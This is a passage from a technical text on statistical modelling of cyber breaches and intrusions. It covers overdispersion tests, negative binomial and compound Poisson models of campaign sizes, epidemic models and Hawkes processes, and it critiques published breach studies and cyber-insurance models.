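Maximum likelihood provides a second test for overdispersion. The log-likelihood of the series is −22.8 under the Poisson model and −15.7 under the best-fitting negative binomial. Twice the difference, 14.2, is the likelihood-ratio statistic. When one model has one more parameter than the other, analysts normally compare this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with 1 degree of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.00016 here.

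The correct p-value is about half that, 0.00008. The standard theory assumes that the estimate of the extra parameter can fall on either side of its value under the simpler model. Here that parameter is 1/r, the variance of the multiplier, which is 0 under the Poisson model and can't be negative. When Poisson data happen to be less variable than expected, the best fit is the Poisson model itself and the statistic is 0. Rodríguez describes the statistic's distribution under the Poisson model as roughly a 50:50 mixture of zero and a chi-squared variable with 1 degree of freedom. Only half of the probability lies above zero, so the usual p-value is halved.

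Halving the p-value does not change the conclusion for a statistic of 14.2, but it lowers the p-value for a statistic of 3.0 from 0.083 to 0.042. In short series even the halved p-value is somewhat too large, because Poisson counts give a statistic of zero more than half the time. With ten counts, this happens about 65% of the time.

The dispersion test and the likelihood-ratio test usually agree. The dispersion test is the better first step because it doesn't require fitting a negative binomial. The likelihood-ratio test works more naturally in a regression with several predictors.

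### US data breaches by day

The best-known application to breach data is *Hype and heavy tails*, by Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016). They used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse database, a public list of US data breaches, and kept the 2,253 breaches between January 2005 and September 2015 that had a count of exposed records. They then counted the breaches made public each day. Most days had none, and few had more than two.

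A Poisson distribution fitted these daily counts very badly (p = 8 × 10^(−10)), while a negative binomial fitted well (p = 0.99, where a high value means no detectable misfit). The researchers then fitted separate models to malicious breaches, such as hacking and insider theft, and to negligent ones, such as lost laptops and accidental publication.

| Type | Mean per day | Shape α (95% interval) | Dispersion index if α = r |
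|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.200 | 1.897 (1.157 to 3.107) | 1.11 |
| Negligent | 0.364 | 0.944 (0.762 to 1.170) | 1.39 |

The last column depends on how α is defined. Some authors write the variance as μ + μ²/α and others as μ + αμ², and Edwards and colleagues do not print their formula. The width of the published interval for malicious breaches shows that α is r, as in the first form. With about 3,900 days of data, an r of 1.897 should have a 95% interval from roughly 1.1 to 3.3, which is close to the published one. If α were 1/r, the interval should run from about 1.5 to 2.4. Reading α as 1/r gives an index of 1.38 for malicious breaches and overstates their excess variance more than threefold.

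Both indices are small, although the Poisson model clearly fails. With thousands of days of data, even slight overdispersion produces a tiny p-value, so the p-value is a poor guide to the amount of clustering.

The negligent breaches are also more overdispersed than the malicious ones, and attack campaigns cannot explain overdispersion in incidents such as lost laptops. Edwards and colleagues suggest that breach rates differ between organisations and between groups of attackers. Fixed differences between organisations would not make the daily totals overdispersed. The researchers also suggest that companies may announce breaches on particular days, such as Fridays or the day before a holiday, to reduce press coverage. The daily counts would then partly reflect the timing of announcements, which could make them overdispersed.

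A Poisson distribution was adequate for breaches of 500,000 records or more, of which 93 were malicious and 121 negligent. The researchers suggest that large breaches either arise from a different process or are too rare to tell a Poisson from a negative binomial. Rarity alone is enough to explain the result. If every breach has the same independent chance of being large, r stays the same while the mean μ falls, so the dispersion index 1 + μ/r moves towards 1. For large breaches, the index would be about 1.01 for malicious ones and 1.03 for negligent ones, while its random error over 3,900 days is about 0.02.

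### Hacks by half-year

Wheatley and colleagues found that the dispersion index of their half-yearly hack counts rose from 2 to 3.5. They fitted a negative binomial with a mean that grows over time, then repeated the fit for larger and larger breaches.

| Smallest breach counted (records) | Hacks | Growth per year | r (standard error) | p-value against Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 623 | 8% | 14.8 (7.0) | 0.0003 |
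| 100,000 | 242 | 11% | 11.9 (7.5) | 0.05 |
| 1 million | 88 | 19% | 4.6 (3.3) | 0.15 |
| 10 million | 41 | 17% | 3.2 (2.8) | 0.47 |

Only the first row of the table is solid evidence of overdispersion. The largest hacks have the smallest r, which would mean the most overdispersion, but the standard errors are so wide that r could be the same in all four rows. The p-values rise for larger hacks because there are fewer events, so a high p-value there is not good evidence that the counts are Poisson.

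Edwards and colleagues found no trend in the frequency of either malicious or negligent breaches, while Wheatley and colleagues found a clear rise in hacks. The two datasets overlap heavily, but Wheatley and colleagues looked at hacks alone, left out small breaches and had two more years of data. They too found no growth when they counted breaches of all types above 50,000 records. Whether the model includes a trend affects the estimate of r, because any growth it leaves out is counted as overdispersion.

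### Intrusions at 41 organisations

Leslie and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory counted confirmed intrusions rather than announced breaches, so their study is closer to the subject. They state in the abstract that the negative binomial fits best, but the evidence in the paper is weaker than that claim suggests.

They did not estimate r from the data but tried several fixed values of γ, which is 1/r, and preferred γ = 0.01, or r = 100. With r = 100, the negative binomial is nearly Poisson for small counts, and at a mean of 5 its variance is 5.25. The negative binomial's dispersion ratio, the leftover variation divided by what the model allows, was 3.04, no better than the Poisson model's 3.0. A likelihood-ratio test found no significant gain, and the published log-likelihood is lower for the negative binomial (−93.7) than for the Poisson model (−92.2). This can happen only because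 γ was fixed. If they had chosen the γ with the highest likelihood, the negative binomial could not have done worse than the Poisson model, which is its limiting case.

A much larger value, γ = 1.31, brought the dispersion ratio down to 1.01, close to the ideal of 1. It also greatly improved the BIC, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra parameters. But this model missed two of the organisations with more than ten intrusions, both of which had far more internet traffic than the rest. The improvement in BIC is also partly automatic, because the score is based on a measure of misfit that shrinks whenever γ grows, as the same errors become smaller relative to the variance the model allows. The BIC was still improving at γ = 1.5, the largest value they tried.

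Leslie and colleagues suspect that one process determines which organisations have no intrusions and another determines how many the others have. A zero-inflated model represents this with one group that always has a count of zero and another whose counts follow a Poisson or negative binomial distribution. The number of zeros alone rarely shows whether such a model is needed. In Rodríguez's example, 30.0% of biochemistry PhD students had published no papers. The Poisson model predicted 21%, the zero-inflated Poisson 29.9% and the plain negative binomial 30.4%. The zero-inflated version makes sense only if there is reason to think that some firms can't be victims at all, for instance because they don't run the affected software.

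An r from this kind of study describes how much organisations differ from each other, so it can't be used as the r of a yearly total.

### When a trend looks like clustering

The dispersion test assumes one mean for the whole series. If the mean changes, the counts spread out even when every event is independent.

The Cyentia Institute reports about 450 publicly known incidents a quarter fifteen years ago and about 3,000 in 2024. If the counts were Poisson, with no clustering, and their mean rose in a straight line between those two figures, the variance of the pooled quarterly counts would be more than 300 times their mean. The dispersion test would then give overwhelming evidence of clustering even though there was none. Cyentia attributes some of the early increase to new disclosure laws, so part of the rise may not reflect more attacks.

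The index of 15.29 in *Malware in the Future?* includes such a drift. The yearly number of events rose with the number of customers the security provider was protecting, which accounted for 70% of the variation between years. The researchers could not publish the customer numbers, so outsiders cannot recompute the index per customer. Some of the clustering is probably real, though, because the researchers identified bursts in 36 of the 366 weeks, and a rising customer count does not easily explain a sudden spike that fades again.

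When the number of firms under observation is known, the analyst can model the rate per firm by including that number as an exposure offset, a term that makes the expected count proportional to it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an offset in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* to model reports of AI-related harm. For deepfakes, they fit a negative binomial regression with an offset based on the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools, and they add search interest from Google Trends to account for press attention. They warn that such proxies for exposure are imperfect. Intrusion data usually allow a better measure, because a security provider knows how many clients it had each year.

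A trend in the rate can go into the model in the same way. The analyst fits a mean μ_i for each period, and the test statistic becomes Σ(k_i − μ_i)²/μ_i, with one degree of freedom lost for each fitted parameter. Rodríguez cautions that this treats all remaining misfit as random variation, so the model for the mean has to be right. Cyentia's series rose, levelled off around 2013 and rose again from about 2019, so a straight line would miss both bends and the misfit would look like overdispersion. A curve that is too flexible hides real overdispersion. In the invented series, a curve free to peak in year five would treat the eight-victim campaign as part of the trend, leaving no excess variation to explain.

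The invented series has no trend worth modelling. The mean year across its victims is 5.6, close to the 5.5 expected under a constant rate.

### The length of the time window

Analysts often count intrusions by day, month or year because the data came that way, but the choice of interval can decide the test result. The invented series leaves the dates within year five open, so a poisoned update could hit all eight firms in one month, or the intruder could compromise one firm a month for eight months. In both versions, each remaining victim falls in a month of its own.

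| Window | Dispersion index | D | 5% threshold | Poisson rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two periods of five years | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | No |
| Five periods of two years | 6.0 | 23.9 | 9.5 | Yes |
| Ten years | 5.4 | 48.9 | 16.9 | Yes |
| 120 months, campaign in one month | 4.9 | 586 | 145 | Yes |
| 120 months, campaign over eight months | 0.9 | 106 | 145 | No |

Very long windows leave too few counts to test, while short windows split a slow campaign into pieces that look like separate events. The window should be longer than a typical campaign, so yearly counts are reasonable for campaigns that last weeks or months. It is best to choose the window before running the test, because an analyst who tries several and reports the most striking result is likely to find clustering by chance.

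The estimate of r also depends on the length of the counting window. If successive periods are independent, combining them adds their means and variances, so the dispersion index stays the same. The index is 1 + μ/r, so r must grow in proportion to μ. The daily r of 1.897 for malicious breaches would become about 350 for a half-year, and using 1.897 in a half-year model would greatly overstate the clustering.

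If breaches on different days were independent, the half-yearly index for malicious breaches would be about 1.1, the same as the daily index. Wheatley and colleagues found an index of 2 to 3.5 for hacks, with an r of 14.8. The two studies' datasets differ somewhat, but the gap is large, which suggests that busy days tend to fall near other busy days. A model of independent daily counts leaves out this pattern, called autocorrelation.

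The same reasoning casts doubt on a result in *Hype and heavy tails*. A security company had reported a 62% jump in breaches from 2012 to 2013, and Edwards and colleagues found a jump that large in 14.0% of the year-to-year changes in their simulations. Their published estimates imply about 206 breaches a year with a standard deviation of about 16, so a 62% jump would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 year-to-year changes. Unless the simulations had some source of variation that the paper does not describe, the 14.0% looks like a mistake, and independent daily counts can't explain the jump as noise.

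### Short series

With few years of data, the test often misses overdispersion. If the true dispersion index is 2, the statistic D averages 9 × 2 = 18 over ten years, barely above the 5% threshold of 16.9, so the analyst will detect the overdispersion about half the time.

| True dispersion index | Chance of detection, 10 years | Chance of detection, 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 26% | 39% |
| 2 | 49% | 72% |
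| 3 | 78% | 95% |
| 5 | 95% | over 99% |

These figures treat D as a chi-squared variable multiplied by the true index. For an index of 2, reaching the usual target of an 80% chance of detection requires about 26 years of data, and very few security teams have records that long. The table probably overstates the chance of detection for intrusion counts, because much of their variance comes from rare large campaigns that may not happen during the period.

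A nonsignificant result is weak evidence for the Poisson model. An analyst who gets D = 14 from ten years of data can't reject an index of 1, but an index of 2 or 3 would fit those data as well or better. Reporting the estimated index, here 14/9 ≈ 1.6, along with a range is more informative.

The worst case is the group of 100 firms with one shared campaign. Its ten-year record will most likely contain no victims, in which case the mean is zero and the analyst can't calculate D.

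## Modelling campaigns and their sizes with a compound Poisson process

The negative binomial fit in the last section used only the yearly totals. A compound Poisson process also uses the campaign table. Campaigns arrive as a Poisson process at a rate of λ a year, each campaign has a random size S, and the year's victim count is the sum of the sizes. The model assumes the sizes are independent of one another and of the number of campaigns.

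### Mean and variance

To find the mean and variance, sort the campaigns by size. Campaigns with exactly s victims arrive at a rate of λ_s = λP(S = s) a year. Their yearly number is a Poisson count with mean and variance λ_s, and it is independent of the number of campaigns of any other size. Each of these campaigns adds s victims, so together they contribute sλ_s to the mean and s²λ_s to the variance. Summing over all sizes gives

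mean = λE[S]

variance = λE[S²]

dispersion index = E[S²] / E[S]

The campaign rate cancels out of the index, so doubling the number of campaigns doesn't change it. The variance depends on the square of campaign size, so one campaign with ten victims adds as much variance as a hundred campaigns with one victim each.

The invented series has seven campaigns in ten years, six with one victim and one with eight, so λ = 0.7, E[S] = 14/7 = 2 and E[S²] = 70/7 = 10. The model then gives a mean of 1.4 victims a year and a variance of 7.0, close to the sample variance of 7.6.

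The model also requires the campaigns to arrive as a Poisson process. The yearly campaign counts passed the dispersion test, although ten years of data could hide moderate clustering. If campaigns did cluster, with a dispersion index of φ, the index for victims would be

Var(S)/E[S] + φE[S]

which is 3 + 2φ for this series. At φ = 2, which might happen if several groups rushed to use each new software flaw, the victim index would be 7 instead of 5.

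| Victims in a year | Observed | Negative binomial, r = 0.44 | Compound Poisson, recorded sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 18% | 30% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 3 to 8 | 0% | 17% | 7% |
| 9 or more | 10% | 2.4% | 4.6% |

The compound Poisson column fits better, but partly because its campaign sizes come from the same ten years of data. It gives every campaign a 6/7 chance of one victim and a 1/7 chance of eight, so it unrealistically rules out campaigns with five victims or twenty.

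### Fourteen victims, about three independent events

If all 14 victims were independent, the standard error of the yearly rate would be √14/10 = 0.37. In the compound model, the estimated variance of the ten-year total is the sum of the squared campaign sizes, 70, so the standard error is √70/10 = 0.84.

We can express the difference as an effective number of independent events. A rate estimated from n independent events has a relative error of 1/√n. Here the relative error is 0.84/1.4 = 60%, which is what 2.8 independent events would give. In general,

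effective number = (ΣS)² / ΣS²

or the number of victims divided by the dispersion index. Fourteen victims therefore carry about as much information on the victim rate as three independent intrusions. To bring the relative error down to 20%, the analyst would need 25 effective events, which means 125 victims, or about 89 years of data at this rate. If the victims were independent, 18 years would be enough.

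The campaign rate is easier to estimate than campaign sizes. Seven campaigns in ten years give a relative error of 38%, and the exact 95% interval for λ runs from 0.28 to 1.44 a year. Because the model treats the number of campaigns and their sizes as independent, an analyst can estimate each separately. Reporting both is more useful than reporting a single victim rate, which hides how much less certain the sizes are.

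### Logarithmic sizes give the negative binomial

Suppose that campaign sizes follow a logarithmic distribution, which gives one victim the highest probability and larger sizes steadily less:

P(S = s) = θ^s / (sL), where L = −ln(1 − θ)

and θ is between 0 and 1. Yearly victim totals then follow a negative binomial distribution exactly. The proof uses generating functions. The generating function of a count is the average of z raised to the power of the count, and it determines the whole distribution. For logarithmic sizes it is

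G(z) = −ln(1 − θz) / L

A year with m campaigns has the generating function G(z)^m, since the sizes are independent. Averaging over a Poisson number of campaigns gives

Σ e^(−λ) (λ^m / m!) G(z)^m = exp(λ[G(z) − 1])

If we set λ = rL, this becomes

exp(−r ln(1 − θz) + r ln(1 − θ)) = ((1 − θ) / (1 − θz))^r

which is the generating function of a negative binomial with dispersion parameter r and θ = μ/(r + μ). The previous section obtained the same distribution from a yearly rate that varies. Here the rate is constant and the extra variance comes entirely from the sizes.

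If campaigns arrive as a Poisson process and their sizes follow a logarithmic distribution, an analyst can calculate the campaign rate and mean campaign size from a negative binomial fitted to the intrusion counts. For a fitted mean μ and dispersion parameter r, the campaign rate is λ = r ln(1 + μ/r) and the mean campaign size is μ/λ.

| Source of the estimate | Campaigns a year | Mean size |
|---|---|---|
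| Negative binomial, r = 0.1 (low end of the 95% interval) | 0.27 | 5.2 |
| Negative binomial, r = 0.32 (method of moments) | 0.54 | 2.6 |
| Negative binomial, r = 0.44 (maximum likelihood) | 0.63 | 2.2 |
| Negative binomial, r = 2 (high end of the 95% interval) | 1.06 | 1.3 |
| Campaign table | 0.70 | 2.0 |

Both point estimates are close to the values in the campaign table, even though the negative binomial fit used only yearly totals. But the interval for r is so wide that the totals alone are also consistent with an average of one campaign every four years, with five victims each.

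The conversion makes sense only if campaigns cause the extra variance, and the evidence that they do is in the campaign table, not the yearly totals.

The logarithmic distribution doesn't fit these sizes very well. With r = 0.32, about 48% of campaigns would have a single victim, and the chance that at least six of seven campaigns would have only one is about 5%. The distribution predicts more campaigns with two to seven victims than the series contains.

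### Drawing victims from the firms exposed

When an analyst knows how many firms a campaign could reach, a binomial distribution is the natural choice. Suppose each campaign compromises each of K firms independently with probability q. The mean size is Kq, and the dispersion index is

E[S²] / E[S] = 1 + (K − 1)q

Campaigns that reach none of the firms don't affect this ratio, because they add nothing to either average. The rate λ excludes them because it counts only campaigns with at least one victim.

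To get an index of 5 with 50 firms, q must be about 8%. Most campaigns would then have about four victims, and only 6% would have exactly one, whereas six of the seven campaigns in the invented series had exactly one. No single value of q describes a group in which most intruders pick one firm and a few hit many. Letting q differ between campaigns solves this, and the index becomes 1 + (K − 1)E[q²]/E[q].

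Gabriela Zeller and Matthias Scherer, actuarial researchers, developed a more detailed version for insurers in *A Comprehensive Model for Cyber Risk based on Marked Point Processes* (2021). A marked point process is a series of events in time that each carry extra information, here the set of firms affected and the strength of the attack. The model has two streams of incidents. Idiosyncratic incidents hit one firm at a time, at a rate that depends on the firm's industry, size, data, suppliers and security. Systemic events can hit several firms at once and typically arise from a vulnerability that many firms share.

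1. Systemic events arrive as a Poisson process whose rate may change over time.
2. Each event is either general or confined to one industry.
3. Every firm within its reach is affected independently, with the same probability.
4. The event has a random strength between 0 and 1, and an affected firm suffers a loss only if its security level is below that strength.

The number of firms an event hits follows a mixture of binomials, and the yearly total is compound Poisson. Zeller and Scherer prove that the total from systemic events is overdispersed whenever an event can reach more than one firm.

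Confining each event to one industry greatly lowers the dispersion index. Suppose there are 50 firms, split evenly across five industries, and an event affects each firm within its reach with probability 0.2. If every event can reach all 50 firms, the index is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. If every event stays within one industry, it is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. Idiosyncratic incidents also lower the overall index, which is the average of the indices for events and idiosyncratic incidents, weighted by the number of victims each contributes.

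Zeller and Scherer simulated an invented portfolio of 500 firms 50,000 times with shared events and 50,000 times without them, keeping each firm's incident rate the same. Without shared events, the largest number of losses in a year fell to about 17% of its value with them. For groups of 50 firms, the loss that an insurer would exceed in only one year in a hundred fell by about half. Premiums based on each firm's average loss barely changed. For a small manufacturer with weak security, the premium was 2.08 units with shared events and 2.12 without. An insurer that ignored shared events could therefore charge roughly the right premiums but hold far too little capital.

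These numbers illustrate the model rather than measure real risk. Zeller and Scherer chose the parameters from earlier literature and expert judgment because no available dataset separated systemic events from the rest. In a later working paper, *Is accumulation risk in cyber systematically underestimated?* (2023), they argue that insurers should treat modelling as one part of a chain that includes risk assessment and claims settlement. For example, if claims handlers log one poisoned update as eight separate hacks, the modeller can't tell that they were one campaign.

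Other insurance models represent a shared cause through the attack rate rather than the campaign size. Awiszus and colleagues describe Cox processes, in which the rate is random and several firms can share it. The gamma-distributed rate that produces the negative binomial is a simple case. *A Bivariate Compound Dynamic Contagion Process for Cyber Insurance* (2020) describes shared shocks that arrive at a constant rate and raise the attack rate for two lines of business at once. Victims still arrive one at a time in both models, so these models suit a flaw that attackers exploit over weeks better than an update that compromises many firms overnight.

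### One campaign supplies most of the variance

In the invented series, the eight-victim campaign contributes 64 of the 70 in the sum of squared campaign sizes, so the estimated index depends almost entirely on that campaign's size.

| Victims in the largest campaign | Victims in ten years | Dispersion index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 14 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 22 | 11.9 |

Chance also strongly affects how much clustering a record shows. If eight-victim campaigns arrive once a decade on average, 37% of ten-year records contain none and 26% contain at least two. An analyst whose record contained none would conclude that there is no clustering.

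A longer record normally solves this problem, but it may not if campaign sizes have a heavy tail, where the probability that a campaign has at least s victims falls only as a power of s, such as s^(−α). When α is 2 or less, E[S²] is infinite. The sample index ΣS²/ΣS then keeps rising as data accumulate, because eventually a new campaign adds more to ΣS² than all earlier ones together. With α = 1.5, ten times as many campaigns would roughly double the index.

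No campaign can reach more firms than the group contains, so in practice the variance is finite but depends on the size of the group. The table below uses α = 1.5 and assumes that a campaign whose modelled size exceeds the number of firms in the group compromises all of them.

| Firms in the group | Mean campaign size | Dispersion index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| 500 | 2.5 | 33 |
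| 5,000 | 2.6 | 107 |

The mean size hardly changes once the group exceeds 50 firms, while the index more than triples with each tenfold increase in the number of firms. An index estimated from one population therefore can't be applied to a larger or smaller one, even if the attackers behave identically.

Studying a small part of a population hides clustering. If an analyst picks k of K firms at random, the amount by which the index exceeds 1 is multiplied by (k − 1)/(K − 1). A random sample of ten of the 50 invented firms would have an expected index of 1.7, and a sample of five would have one of 1.3. Ten years of counts would seldom be enough to distinguish an index that low from 1, even though the campaigns in the population are just as large.

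### Measured campaign sizes

Few published studies measure campaign sizes. The Cyentia Institute comes closest with its work on "ripple events", incidents in which the harm spreads to several organisations. Its *2021 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (2021) includes only events involving three or more companies. The data come from a commercial database of publicly reported incidents, formerly Advisen's and now Zywave's. According to RiskRecon's *Ripples Across the ATT&CK Surface*, the database links organisations involved in the same incident, so it contains something close to a campaign identifier.

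| Source | Events | Organisations | Average per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute's *Policy Implications Of Faulty Risk Models And How To Fix Them* (2020) | 813 | 5,437 | 6.7 |
| RiskRecon | 830 | 5,820 downstream | 7.0 |
| Cyentia Institute's *2025 Ripples Across the Risk Surface* (2025) | More than 1,500 | More than 12,000 receiving | About 8 |

The last two rows exclude the organisation where the incident began. In the 2020 data, each event involved between 3 and 131 firms, and Vumetric's *A multi-party data breach creates 26x the financial damage of single-party breach* (2021) gives a median of 4 for a slightly later set of 897 events.

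These figures allow a rough test of the size distribution. A logarithmic distribution restricted to sizes of three or more, with a mean of 6.7, has a median of 5, which is reasonably close to the observed median. But it would produce an event with 131 or more firms in only about four of every million datasets of this size. A power law with α ≈ 1.7, which has infinite variance, fits much better. It has the right mean and a median of 4, and it predicts about one event of at least 131 firms among the 813 events. A fit to a median, a mean and a maximum from two editions of a study is only suggestive, but it is a good reason not to rely on a logarithmic size distribution to forecast the worst year.

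If the 813 sizes average 6.7 and range from 3 to 131, the dispersion index for these events alone must lie between about 9.5 and 75. Cyentia Institute's *IRIS Tsunami* (2021) shows that 131 is not a reliable upper limit. It examines 50 very large multi-party events, each ranked in the top 30 for losses, records or firms involved. The median event involved 31 secondary organisations, and the largest involved 800. Adding one event of 800 to the other 813 would raise the index to somewhere between 111 and 168.

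These figures exclude incidents with one or two victims, and including them would lower the index considerably. Advisen's database held 92,000 events in 2020. If all the events not counted here were unconnected incidents at single firms, the overall index would be about 1.5 to 5. Some of them surely belong to unrecognised campaigns, so the true value is probably higher.

The proportion of incidents that involve several firms varies widely between databases. Ripple events were about 1% of Advisen's records. *Cyber risk modeling within the SIR epidemic framework* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84% of 1,933 cyber incidents in a database of operational losses, mostly at financial institutions, involved more than one firm. Internal fraud was the most common category in that database, and its incidents may not be intrusions.

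Cyentia's event sizes also can't be used directly in an intrusion model, because they include organisations that suffered harm without an intrusion of their own, such as the clients of hacked suppliers in the MOVEit case. Some of its ripple events are fraud or attacks that only take websites offline.

The model also assumes that all of a campaign's victims fall in the same yearly count, which fails if the campaign lasts longer than a year. Security Magazine's *Measuring the impact of multi-party security breaches* (2021) reports that a typical ripple event takes 379 days to reach 75% of its victims, though some of that time may be delay in reporting. If the eight-victim campaign had compromised four firms in each of two years, the expected yearly index would fall from 5 to 2.7, and counts in neighbouring years would no longer be independent.

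### Epidemic models of a single campaign

A compound Poisson process takes campaign sizes as given. Epidemic models are attempts to explain them by describing how a single campaign grows. The simplest, the SIR model, divides firms into susceptible, infected and removed (recovered or secured). Infected firms pass on the malware at one rate and move to the removed group at another.

The final size depends mainly on the reproduction number R₀, the number of firms that one infected firm would infect if all the others were susceptible. In a large population, the fraction z that the outbreak eventually reaches satisfies

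z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

An outbreak with R₀ below 1 dies out. At R₀ = 1.1 it reaches 18% of firms, at 1.5 it reaches 58% and at 2 it reaches 80%. Slightly faster patching can therefore turn a large campaign into a small one. In the standard random version of the model, an outbreak that starts from one firm with R₀ = 1.5 dies out early two times in three. Campaigns then hit either a few firms or more than half of them. This pattern looks much more like the invented series than like a logarithmic distribution.

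Hillairet and colleagues adapted the SIR model to insurance in 2026. The transmission and recovery rates in their model fluctuate at random to represent changing conditions. They split each firm into subunits, such as departments or production sites. Infection can reach a subunit from outside the firm or from another subunit of the same firm. An infected subunit loses a random share of its revenue until it recovers.

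One study fitted a contagion model to attacks attributed to the LockBit ransomware group between May and July 2024, and applied it to 2,929 firms in the Paris region. With 50% probability, the insurer would have to cover losses of up to two days' revenue over a 100-day episode. To model many episodes, the study adds up the losses from a random number of them, assuming these losses are independent and identically distributed. This has the same structure as the compound model, with the epidemic model giving the distribution of losses per episode.

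Three months of attacks by one group are a narrow basis for that distribution. A good fit to the timing also would not show that victims infected each other, because a criminal group working through a list of targets could produce a similar rise and fall in attacks. In that case R₀ would have no physical meaning, and forecasts of the benefit of faster patching could be badly wrong.

He and colleagues use the SIR equations to model the yearly number of incidents from 1970 to 2021. They state that their transmission rate does not imply direct contagion between firms. Their model can help an insurer forecast annual claims, but it can't provide a distribution for S, because that requires the dates and victims of individual campaigns.

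## Modelling intrusions that lead to further intrusions with a Hawkes process

A compound Poisson process assigns each campaign its full size when it arrives. This fits a poisoned software update, but not an intruder who uses passwords stolen from one firm to enter the next. A Hawkes process fits the second case because each event temporarily raises the rate of later events. The chain of compromises from Trivy, a security scanner, to LiteLLM is a plausible example.

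### A rate that jumps after each event

The intensity h(t) is the rate of events at time t, given everything that happened before. Over a very short interval dt, the chance of an event is h(t)dt. In a Hawkes process,

h(t) = λ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

where the sum runs over all past event times tᵢ. The base rate λ covers events that no earlier event caused. The function φ, called the kernel, gives the amount that an event of a certain age adds to the rate. Most studies use an exponential kernel, φ(u) = m e^(−δu). Each event then adds m to the rate at once, and the addition decays with a half-life of 0.69/δ.

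Suppose a group of firms has a base rate of 0.5 intrusions a month, with m = 1 and δ = 2 per month, so the excess over the base rate halves about every ten days. The first intrusion lifts the rate from 0.5 to 1.5. Half a month later the rate has dropped to 0.87, and a second intrusion lifts it to 1.87. If no more intrusions occur, the rate falls to about 0.53 after two more months.

### Chains of events and the branching ratio

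The branching ratio n is the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. It equals the area under the kernel, which is m/δ for an exponential one, or 0.5 in the example. Each event has n direct offspring on average, these have n² between them, and so on, so the average chain contains

1 + n + n² + … = 1/(1 − n)

events, including the first. This requires n below 1. Above 1, a chain can grow without limit. The long-run rate of events is λ/(1 − n), and a fraction n of all events are ones that an earlier event triggered. The base rate has the same symbol as the campaign rate because each untriggered event starts a chain, and a chain is the Hawkes version of a campaign.

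Chains are independent of one another, so over a long period the Hawkes process is a compound Poisson process in which S is the size of a chain. Its dispersion index is therefore E[S²]/E[S]. A chain consists of its first event plus the chains that start from the direct offspring, whose number is Poisson with mean n. By the variance formula for compound sums, the variance of S is nE[S²]. It is also E[S²] − E[S]², and setting the two equal gives E[S²] = E[S]²/(1 − n) = 1/(1 − n)³. Dividing by the mean size gives

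dispersion index = 1/(1 − n)²

| Branching ratio n | Mean chain size | Long-run dispersion index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |

The dispersion index rises steeply as the branching ratio n approaches 1, so a modest error in a high n causes a large error in the forecast of a bad year.

Short counting windows cut chains into pieces and lower the index. With an exponential kernel, the index for a window of length T is

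D − (D − 1)(1 − e^(−gT))/(gT)

where D is the long-run index and g = δ − m. In the example, D is 4, but monthly counts have an index of 2.1 and yearly counts one of 3.75.

This window effect could explain why Wheatley and colleagues' half-yearly counts were much more overdispersed than Edwards and colleagues' daily ones. A Hawkes process with n between 0.3 and 0.5 and a half-life of two to four days would match both studies, but so would a breach rate that rose and fell over weeks for reasons unrelated to earlier breaches.

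### Fitting the model and checking the fit

Analysts usually fit a Hawkes process by maximum likelihood. For events at times t₁, t₂ and so on over a period of length T, the log-likelihood is

ln L = Σ ln h(tᵢ) − ∫ h(t) dt

The first term is large if the model gives a high rate at the moments when events happened, and the second penalises a high rate the rest of the time. With an exponential kernel the calculation is quick. If A₁ = 0 and

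Aᵢ = e^(−δ(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁)) (1 + Aᵢ₋₁)

then h(tᵢ) = λ + mAᵢ, so a computer can update the rate from one event to the next without going back through the whole history. It then searches for the values of λ, m and δ that make ln L largest.

Fitting a Hawkes process requires the time of each event, and fits to average counts can be badly wrong. Boumezoued and colleagues simulated three years of attacks with a true branching ratio of 0.33. Maximum likelihood estimated the ratio at 0.36, but a method that matched expected numbers of attacks in two-day blocks estimated it at 0.97, because a low base rate with strong triggering can produce the same average as a high base rate with weak triggering.

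To check the fit, analysts rescale time by replacing the gap between two events with the integral of h(t) over that gap, so that time runs faster when the model's rate is high. In the earlier example, the half-month between the first two intrusions becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)) ≈ 0.57. If the model is right, the rescaled gaps are independent and follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the rescaled gaps with this distribution, and a low p-value indicates a poor fit.

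The p-value is usually too high because the analyst estimated the parameters from the same events used in the test. The test also doesn't account for the order of the gaps, so it's worth checking separately that successive rescaled gaps are uncorrelated.

### Autocorrelation in breach records

The usual argument for a Hawkes process starts from autocorrelation. Hillairet and Lopez (2021) told an insurance webinar that a steady Poisson process is unsuitable for cyber events because it requires the gaps between events to be independent, and they are not.

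Other models can also handle autocorrelation. *Dynamic Cyber Risk Estimation with Competitive Quantile Autoregression* (Dzhamtyrova and Maple, 2021) describes an earlier analysis of US hacking breaches that found significant autocorrelation both in the gaps between breaches and in the number of records lost. That analysis predicted each gap from previous gaps, without assuming that one breach causes another. Dzhamtyrova and Maple instead predicted chosen percentiles of the next gap. Their basic version failed a coverage test at one percentile, and a version that updates its forecast with every new breach did better.

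Autocorrelation is therefore evidence against a constant-rate Poisson process, but it does not show that breaches trigger each other.

### Excitation between services and between types of breach

When events fall into groups, each group can have its own intensity, and an event in one group can raise the rate in another. For group j,

hⱼ(t) = λⱼ + Σ φⱼₖ(t − tᵢ)

where the sum covers every past event in every group and k is the group of event i. The single n becomes a table with one branching ratio for each pair of groups, and chains stay finite if the largest eigenvalue of that table, which measures its overall strength, is below 1.

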